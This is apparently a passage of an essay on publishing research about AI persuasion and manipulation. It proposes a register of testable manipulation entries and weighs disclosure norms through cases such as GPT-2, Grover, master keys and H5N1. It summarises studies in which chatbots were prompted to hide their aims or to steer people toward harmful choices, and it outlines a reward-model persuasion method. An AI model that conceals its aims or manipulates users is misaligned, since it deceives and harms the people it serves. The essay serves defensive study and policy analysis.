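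The register would probably be more useful with one entry for each fix than with one for each psychological tendency. Each entry would then describe a gap in a procedure, such as "this bank sends large first-time payments without a call-back". The bank is responsible for that gap, and someone can test for it and close it on a specific date. The entry wouldn't need to describe the victims.

The lack of a complete fix does not by itself rule out a register of human tendencies. CVE lists flaws in products that no longer get updates, and marks them "unsupported-when-assigned". But people can't replace their trust in authority the way they can replace an unsupported router.

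### Stigma and targeting

Ben and colleagues say their most contested decision was to catalogue victims' characteristics. A label such as "socially isolated" can be humiliating, and a bank that has it on file might use it for something other than fraud prevention.

Their first reply is that "weakness" describes a condition that matters in a particular situation, not a deficiency in the person. This distinction is easier to keep in a register than in a call centre, where an employee sees the profile next to a customer's name. Their practical safeguards are more convincing. The agreement bans using profiles for credit, insurance, pricing, account eligibility or any other decision that harms the person, and it requires users to keep audit logs. The operator can withdraw access and must publish a yearly report on who gained or lost it and on confirmed misuse. Profiles may not include race, ethnicity,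 religion or sexual orientation, and reviewers must check other factors for hidden discrimination.

Age bands may appear, though, and so may indirect measures of how carefully someone thinks. Both could help protect people, but they are also what a dishonest salesperson would most like to know. The rules can do little about a bank employee who remembers which customers are easily persuaded.

The evidence for many profiles is also weak. In the studies of AI manipulation described earlier, personal traits poorly predicted who would be manipulated. If a profile is wrong, the people it describes are stigmatized without being better protected, and others who need a warning may not get one. Anyone proposing a profile should therefore have to show that it predicts losses better than a simple rule, such as warning everyone who makes an unusual payment.

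The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy defends openness by arguing that people who want to do harm will learn these techniques anyway, while the public can avoid attacks it knows about. This argument works well for old tricks like the grandparent scam, but less well for a new, precise result about which groups fall for which messages.

### An entry that someone could test

A better entry would record an experiment instead of a general weakness. The entry below uses the British study from July 2026 that tested labels on a persuasive chatbot.

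| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Method | A prompt tells the chatbot to argue for a policy with facts and evidence, and to hide its aim |
| Model | A version of GPT-5.6, as of July 2026 |
| Population | 1,500 British adults; 60 policies; two to six rounds of conversation |
| Effect | Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 (about 10 to 15) |
| Comparison | Opinions before and after the chat; everyone in the study had one |
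| Countermeasure | Show users the chatbot's aim and instructions, along with an AI label |
| Effect of countermeasure | The rise was 6.8 points smaller than with the label alone (about 4 to 10) |
| Who can apply it | The chatbot's operator |
| Duration | Unknown; tested only straight after the chat |
| Expiry date | 1 February 2027, unless someone repeats the test |

The ranges in brackets are approximate 95% confidence intervals. They assume 500 people in each of the three groups and a standard deviation of 25 points in how far individual opinions moved, which is a guess. The margins of error for one group's average and for the gap between two groups are then

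$$1.96 \times \frac{25}{\sqrt{500}} \approx 2.2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.96 \times 25 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{500}} \approx 3.1$$

A real entry would take its ranges from the study's data.

Entries would expire because models change. GPT-4o gained 3.5 points in seven months. At that pace, a model's effect would move by more than the 2.2-point margin in under five months, so a six-month limit is fairly generous. Expired entries would stay in the register, marked as out of date. The countermeasure also needs retesting, in case people have got used to the notice.

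Another team could check this entry with about 210 people in each of two groups, which would give an 80% chance of detecting a 6.8-point gap, using the same guess about the spread of opinions. If the gap were close to zero, the register could withdraw the countermeasure. The bail entry contains no numerical prediction, so no experiment could contradict it in this way.

The sample entry has no severity score because a single number would hide how much is still unknown. A shift of 12.6 points may matter a great deal in a close referendum and very little in a chat about a policy nobody is voting on. The harm also depends on how many people have the conversation and how long the effect lasts, which the experiment did not measure. The entry has no victim profile either, so it doesn't help a manipulator choose targets.

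### Who could maintain it

Charm Security could run its own register, and has begun a pilot in which partner organizations act as numbering authorities. But a company in the fraud-prevention business has an interest in high severity scores and in patches that look effective. CISA made a similar argument in 2025 against handing CVE to a private body, warning that private entities face conflicts of interest. (CISA was also defending its own role. By June 2026 there were plans to write that role into law, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, reported.)

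CVE can leave much of the work to software vendors, but human judgement has no vendor, so different organizations would have to maintain different entries. Banks and fraud regulators are best placed to maintain the scam entries, since they can see how much money victims lose and whether a patch reduces those losses. A group of universities would be well suited to maintain the entries about persuasion. The team behind each experiment could write the entry and have an editor from outside the team check it. AI developers should be able to challenge entries about their models, as vendors can in CVE, where a disputed entry stays on the list with an explanation.

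Governments could help pay for the register, but no single government should control it, since some governments run influence campaigns themselves. CVE, the public list of software vulnerabilities, nearly closed in 2025, which is another reason to have several funders. The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed that other countries share the cost and governance of CVE.

The register would also have to stay small. At £5 a participant, retesting the sample entry would cost about £2,100, and retesting fifty such entries twice a year would cost about £210,000, plus staff. NIST built up a backlog when software entries arrived faster than it could process them. A software entry still identifies a real flaw when its extra details are missing, but a persuasion entry that nobody retests may describe a model that no longer exists.

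## How much detail to publish

The sample register entry for the British chatbot experiment describes the prompt in one line. Researchers who run such an experiment could also release the full prompt, the conversations, their code or a ready-to-run chatbot. Each would help different people, so a team that decides to publish still has to choose what to include.

### Who gains from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe proposed a general way to compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. They doubted that society's vulnerabilities can be patched as easily as those in software.

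How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have discovered the finding themselves or learned it from other attackers anyway, and on whether they can use it. To use it, they have to find the paper, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out, which may be nothing for a finished attack program and a great deal for a paper on enriching uranium.

The same considerations apply to defenders. A warning adds nothing if they already know about the problem. Its benefit also depends on how many people will work on a solution once they hear of the problem, whether a good solution exists, and how easily that solution can be spread. Some knowledge helps attackers much more than defenders. For example, the design of a uranium centrifuge helps someone build a bomb but is no use for building a bomb shelter.

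Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers choose the publication policy they would want their whole field to follow. Researchers often argue that publishing does no harm because another team will soon publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe reject this reasoning because every team could make the same argument.

Publication makes the least difference to the most capable attackers, who would work the method out for themselves, and to the least capable, who could not use it even after reading the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range in between the "Goldilocks zone", where attackers can apply a finding but could not have made it. The zone is wider when a discovery is so hard that almost nobody else could make it independently, or when the researchers release it in a form that anyone can use.

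Some invented numbers illustrate how much the form of publication matters. Suppose 1,000 amateurs, 50 skilled groups (such as criminal gangs or political consultancies with technical staff) and 5 state agencies want to use a new persuasion method. The table gives the share of each category that has a working version after a year.

| What the researchers release | Amateurs | Skilled groups | State agencies | Total number of attackers |
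|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 2% | 60% | 4 |
| A paper describing the method | 0% | 20% | 80% | 14 |
| The paper and a ready-made tool | 20% | 80% | 100% | 245 |

If $N_g$ is the number of attackers of type $g$, $d_g$ the share who would have the method anyway and $u_g$ the share who have it after publication, then publication adds

$$\sum_g N_g\,(u_g - d_g)$$

attackers. The paper adds 10, nine of them skilled groups. The paper and tool together add 241, of whom 200 are amateurs.

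If amateurs do little damage, counting attackers exaggerates the difference between publishing the paper alone and releasing the tool with it. If a skilled group does ten times as much harm as an amateur, and a state agency a hundred times as much, publishing the paper alone increases total harm by about 61%, while releasing both increases it by about 255%. Releasing the tool is still much worse, but the increase is about four times as large, not 24 times as it is when counting attackers.

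Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research that could be misused will harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that social weaknesses are hard to patch. They also noted that defenders are often large technology companies whose own AI researchers may well have already had the ideas being published. This reason is weaker for persuasion, where the defenders also include banks, schools and volunteer moderators, few of whom have a research team.

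Their conclusion covers only security. They deliberately left out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public control over research, so a paper can fail their test and still be worth publishing.

### GPT-2 and Grover

The first big argument about releasing language models began in February 2019 with GPT-2, an OpenAI model that could write several coherent paragraphs on many subjects. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would publish a technical paper and a much smaller model but withhold the full model, its training code and its data. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing emails.

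OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using the term that Microsoft had dropped nine years earlier. The comparison with software was loose because GPT-2 had no bug for OpenAI to fix during the delay. The company had trained it to write convincing text. The delay gave other people time to prepare and let OpenAI see what they did with the smaller versions.

In May the company released a version about three times the size of the first, and gave the still larger versions to partners in AI and security to study. Before each release, it considered how easily others could build something similar and whether anyone had misused the earlier versions. It released the full model in November.

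By then, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, had replicated GPT-2 and published the result to show that holding it back was futile. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Gokaslan objected that software researchers often wait only about a month before they publish. But that month gives developers time to write a patch, and no comparable fix was coming for people who might read the model's output.

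OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a summary of the company's six-month report. Some of them chose a staged release too. Even so, restraint is fragile when several groups hold the same thing. If each of five groups has a 20% chance of releasing a model regardless of what the others do, the chance that at least one does so is

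$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

The most relaxed group therefore tends to decide for everyone, which is a practical reason to agree on a norm for the whole field.

The University of Washington team behind Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, took a more open approach. It published the code and the smaller models, and gave the largest one to more than 30 research teams that applied for it. Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student on the team, defended this in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. Zellers argued that Grover was not good enough to do much damage, since propagandists need text that stays on message and would need a lot of human labour to direct it. Zellers added that a serious adversary could build a bigger model anyway, because the largest Grover had cost only $35,000 to train. Defenders also needed access to Grover because it was a very good detector, able to tell its own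 articles from human ones with 92% to 97% accuracy, depending on assumptions about the attacker.

The point about cost holds for a government, but it hardly applies to people who have neither $35,000 nor the skill to train a model, and they are the ones a free download helps. The point about detection is stronger, although attackers can also use a released detector to check which articles will get through.

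Zellers was not satisfied with the vetting either, because checking each applicant took a lot of time and the team had made up the rules on its own. The next group with a bigger model might choose different rules. Zellers proposed that reviewers study a smaller version and vote on whether to release the full model. A few months later, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues published the largest model anyway, explaining that other groups had since released large models and that they saw little harm left in releasing theirs.

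Both sides of the dispute could use the language of security. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticized OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When Salesforce released a large model of its own, he accepted that they were dangerous but still favored openness, arguing that the danger was a reason for it, as in information security.

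### What became of the feared harms

OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it released the full GPT-2 in November 2019. Its partners had trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, which showed that misuse was possible. In another partner's survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for a model half the size, so the last step of the release added little credibility.

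The lack of evidence of misuse was only mildly reassuring, because people who download a model can run it in private, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

The first widespread misuse of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, differed somewhat from the misleading political content OpenAI had prepared for. OpenAI's later review listed real cases that had featured less prominently in its forecasts, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

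The harms on the 2019 list did eventually arrive, mostly through newer and better models:

- Spammers used a small version of GPT-4o to write unique messages to 80,000 websites, which helped them get past filters. OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* reports that the activity went unnoticed for four months.
- Scammers used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously foreign. One network often approached American men in their 40s who worked in medicine, by replying to their posts about golf, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes.
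- Accounts that probably originated in China generated comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*.
- An Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under invented bylines, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

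AI was often only a small part of an influence operation. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian front organization in Latin America. It rated the operation Category 5 on a scale that runs to 6 and measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. This was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at that level. Yet Bot Mutiny reports that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to a superior. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of what the organization published seemed to be original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. Another elaborate Russian campaign, built around a fake think tank in Israel, seems to have reached relatively small audiences, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*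 (2026).

OpenAI was therefore broadly right about how people would use language models, but there is little sign that withholding GPT-2 for nine months prevented any of those uses. These reports also cover only people who used OpenAI's own service, where the company could see them and close their accounts, so they contain almost no information about people who run downloaded models.

In 2019, some critics thought GPT-2 was harmless because its users could hardly control what it wrote. Within months, Grover and the Salesforce model accepted instructions such as a headline, which made their output easier to direct. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore advise researchers to assess the line of research a paper belongs to as well as the paper itself. A persuasion method that works poorly on this year's small models may work well on next year's models.

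### What persuasion researchers have released

In the preprint of their study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that all their code and replication materials were publicly available. In the journal version, they specified that the public repository has the aggregated data and the analysis code needed to reproduce the results. They withheld the raw conversations to protect participants' privacy. The full text of the prompts is in the supplement.

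The study's two main findings look very different under Shevlane and Dafoe's framework. The best prompt, a request for facts and evidence, is easy to use but also easy to think of, so almost no attackers fall in the Goldilocks zone, where they could use it but wouldn't have thought of it themselves. Publishing it helped attackers little, and it gave developers a reason to watch for a drop in accuracy when their models try to persuade.

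The reward model has a much wider zone. Skilled groups could follow the description, but most would probably not have thought of it or known that it was worth the expense. They would still need training data. At nine minutes each, replacing the team's 56,283 conversations would take about

$$56{,}283 \times \frac{9}{60} \approx 8{,}400 \text{ hours}$$

of people's time. At £10 an hour, that is £84,000 before fees, which would deter an amateur but not a national campaign or an intelligence agency.

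The raw conversations would save an attacker most of that money, so they may be the most dangerous thing the team could have released. The trained reward model would be even more convenient, but the team trained it through OpenAI's service, which does not give customers a copy to pass on. The two items most useful to an attacker were therefore not released because of participants' privacy and OpenAI's business model. A team that trained an open-weight reward model on conversations between consenting, anonymous volunteers would face neither obstacle and would have to decide for itself whether to publish the model and the conversations.

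The paper also includes a hint for improving the method. The reward model chose among replies to the same prompt, and Hackenburg and colleagues noted that choosing among replies to different prompts would probably work better. The useful part for a defender is that the measured effect is likely to be a lower bound. The researchers could have said that without explaining how to exceed it, although a skilled reader might have guessed how.

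Sabour and colleagues published the prompts that made GPT-4o steer people towards harmful choices. They acknowledged that this might help malicious actors but thought transparency and reproducibility mattered more. They also argued that elaborate prompts add little.

The ratings in Sabour and colleagues' study were mixed. In the money decisions, the assistant with a list of tactics raised ratings of the option it was pushing more than the simpler assistant did (Cohen's *d* of 0.68 versus 0.48, each compared with the neutral assistant). In the decisions about feelings, it raised them less (0.34 versus 0.56). Sabour and colleagues wrote that the tactics strengthened the manipulation in the money decisions. The groups were small, so these differences may be noise, but the results don't give good grounds for saying that the longer prompt, which lists the tactics, is harmless.

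A better argument for publishing the prompts is that developers and outside testers need the exact wording to find out whether newer models still follow them. A dishonest shop that wants its chatbot to push a bad product can write its own instruction without reading any research.

The same team was more careful with the rest. It shares its data, and the code for collecting and analysing them, only with people who ask, give a clear justification and accept a usage agreement. Restricting the data makes sense because they link people's conversations to their self-esteem, personality and social support, and a manipulator could use them to learn how to treat different kinds of people. Restricting the code makes less sense, since a website that shows four options and records ratings is of little use to a manipulator but would save another team weeks of work on a replication.

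Access on request also tends to fail because requests go unanswered. In a study published in 2022, Mirko Gabelica and colleagues requested data from 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share it on request. Only about 7% did so, and most never replied. A restriction meant to keep out manipulators can easily keep out legitimate researchers as well.

### Locks and influenza

Security researchers are used to publishing software vulnerabilities because a patch usually exists by the time they do. Researchers in other fields have had to decide what to publish when no comparable fix existed.

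Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, published an attack on master keys in 2003. In a building with master keys, each pin in a lock can sit at either of two heights, one for the tenant's key and one for the master. The lock opens even if some heights match the tenant's key and others match the master. A tenant can therefore copy their own key, change one cut at a time, and see which changes still open the door. With six pins and seven possible depths, there are $7^6 = 117{,}649$ possible keys, but the tenant needs at most $6 \times 6 = 36$ tests to find the master.

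Locksmiths accused Blaze of irresponsibility. Shevlane and Dafoe describe this as a clash of cultures, since Blaze had learned to publish in computer security, while locksmiths keep trade secrets. Blaze heard that locksmiths had known the trick for a century, had sometimes used it to replace lost master keys, and had never warned their customers. Publication helped dishonest tenants who had a file and some patience, and who were clearly in the Goldilocks zone. But it also let landlords decide for the first time whether the convenience of a master key was worth the risk.

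Many persuasion tactics resemble the master-key trick. Salespeople and scammers have passed them on for generations, so a paper that describes one mostly informs their targets. A new method such as the reward model is different, because salespeople and scammers don't already know it.

The H5N1 papers are a better comparison for that case. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin separately altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus rarely spread between people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it.

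That December, a US government advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* omit the details that would let others repeat the work. Scientists and health officials who needed the details would get them privately. Nobody set up such a system in time, because someone would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries, and laws on exports and freedom of information made private sharing harder. Fouchier had already described the work at a conference in September.

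In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both were out by the end of June. Supporters of publication argued that laboratories could now watch for the dangerous mutations in wild and farmed birds, which required knowing exactly what they were.

US policy has since put more weight on review before an experiment begins. Under rules issued in May 2024, scientists with federal funding were to identify risky work on dangerous pathogens at the start, have their institution review it, and communicate the results in line with an approved risk plan. In May 2025, the day before those rules were due to take effect, President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for the most dangerous experiments and told the White House science office to revise or replace the rules.

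A flu pandemic could kill millions of people, whereas the largest persuasion effects so far are shifts of opinion in paid volunteers. In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, the size of the possible harm multiplies everything else, so controls that suit H5N1 would be excessive for nearly all persuasion research. But persuasion researchers can still learn from the flu case to consider publication early. By the time the board saw the flu papers, the viruses existed, two teams knew how to make them and hundreds of people had heard about the work. A persuasion team that considers what to release before it collects 56,000 conversations has more choices, such as asking participants for permission to share their conversations with vetted researchers.

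### Review before publication

University ethics boards already review persuasion experiments, but mainly to protect the participants. Under US federal rules, the boards should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings among the risks they weigh. A board can therefore approve a study because it debriefs its volunteers properly, without considering whether its findings could harm anyone else.

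A separate check on misuse could be as simple as having someone outside the team, with experience of fraud or influence operations, read the draft and the planned files. This reader might have asked Hackenburg and colleagues whether they needed to include the tip about mixing prompts, or told Sabour and colleagues that they could safely publish their website code. The reader could also point out when a team is about to withhold something scammers already know. Authors are badly placed to judge this themselves because they know their method too well to see how hard it would be for a stranger to use.

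The drawbacks of review depend on how it is run. Models change every few months, so a panel that met only twice a year might approve a warning after it was out of date. Reviewers from AI companies know the most about misuse of their models, but they may want to keep embarrassing results private. Cautious reviewers also have little to gain from approving a paper, since people may blame them if it is misused but will never notice if they block a useful one.

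For most studies, one outside reader and a deadline of two or three weeks should be enough. A panel makes sense for the few that produce a trained persuasion model, a large set of measured conversations, or precise evidence that a particular group falls for a particular message.

### For and against withholding

Companies that build AI can discover a manipulation method even if journals don't publish it, because they can study far more conversations than any university. Hackenburg and colleagues warned that powerful actors with privileged access to such techniques could gain a substantial advantage in shaping public opinion. If academics also withhold their findings, the public will know less about that advantage, and regulators will find it harder to judge whether a company has assessed the risk properly.

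Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Two percentages in the abstract by Sabour and colleagues are wrong, and readers can tell only because the full table is published too. Nobody outside the Zurich team can check its results this way.

The case for withholding rests on the people in the Goldilocks zone. A government does not need a university's code, but a small fraud gang might, and there are many more small gangs than governments. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that a paper without code often prompts others to write it, as happened within months with GPT-2. Still, the delay has some value if defenders use it, and the replicated version may never become as easy to use as a polished release.

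Publication also cannot be undone, which is a reason to release less at first when the risks are unclear. A team that holds back its conversations this year can still release them next year, when it knows more about how people use them.

How much harm spreading a method does depends on what attackers use it for. In a referendum, two campaigns using the same persuasion method would partly cancel each other out, so giving it to everyone may be better than leaving it to the richer side, although voters would then hear more inaccurate claims from both. Scammers do not cancel each other out, since a second scammer does not protect anyone from the first. The argument that openness spreads power more evenly is therefore fairly good for research on political persuasion but poor for research on scams.

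### Choosing what to release

The materials from a persuasion study differ a lot in who needs them and who could misuse them, so "releasing the code" involves several decisions, though researchers often talk about it as one.

| Material | Who needs it | Attackers it helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Summary with the size of the effect | The public, regulators, platforms | Hardly any |
| Aggregated data and analysis code | Critics who want to check the statistics | Hardly any |
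| Description of the method | Developers and other research teams | Skilled groups |
| Exact prompts | People who test new models | Amateurs, if the prompt is hard to think of |
| Raw conversations | Researchers who build detectors or recheck claims | Skilled groups that want training data |
| Training code | Teams that repeat the experiment | Skilled groups that are short of time |
| Trained model or working tool | A few teams that test defences | Amateurs |

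The items in the first two rows should nearly always be public. A description of the method usually should be too, because without it nobody can judge the result or prepare for it. The description can leave out tuning advice that only someone building the system would need. Obvious prompts are worth publishing. If a prompt is surprising and effective, the team can send it to developers and testers first.

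Even a summary can reveal too much when the finding is about people. "People over 75 are more likely to obey a fake message from their bank" is useful to a charity, and most scammers already believe it. But the exact wording that worked best is a ready-made attack, however short it is. The team could publish the size of the effect and the features that banks should look for, and give the message only to banks and email providers. The HVE framework divides its register of scams in a similar way.

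Letting outside researchers analyse raw conversations on a secure computer is often better than withholding them entirely. Medical researchers in several countries already work with patient records this way, taking away only the results. An outside team could likewise recheck the accuracy of an AI's claims without taking away 56,000 examples of successful persuasion. Zellers thought a restricted environment would not work for Grover, because it would either fail to stop misuse or hinder research on defences. That is a serious problem for researchers who need to examine how a model works, but less so for those who want to check a reported percentage.

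Trained persuasion models are the hardest to justify releasing. A few teams may need one to test a detector or a warning, and they can apply for access, as more than 30 did for Grover. The rules for access should be public, and an organization other than the authors, such as a university library or a national data archive, should handle applications and answer within a fixed time. Otherwise access will depend on researchers who may be too busy to reply or may have changed jobs.

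Researchers can also release their defenses first. On the first day, they can publish the full text of a warning that halves a chatbot's influence and only outline the attack it counters. Detectors are harder to release this way because adversaries could use them to learn how to avoid detection. OpenAI acknowledged this risk when it published a detector that caught about 95% of the text generated by the full GPT-2 model.
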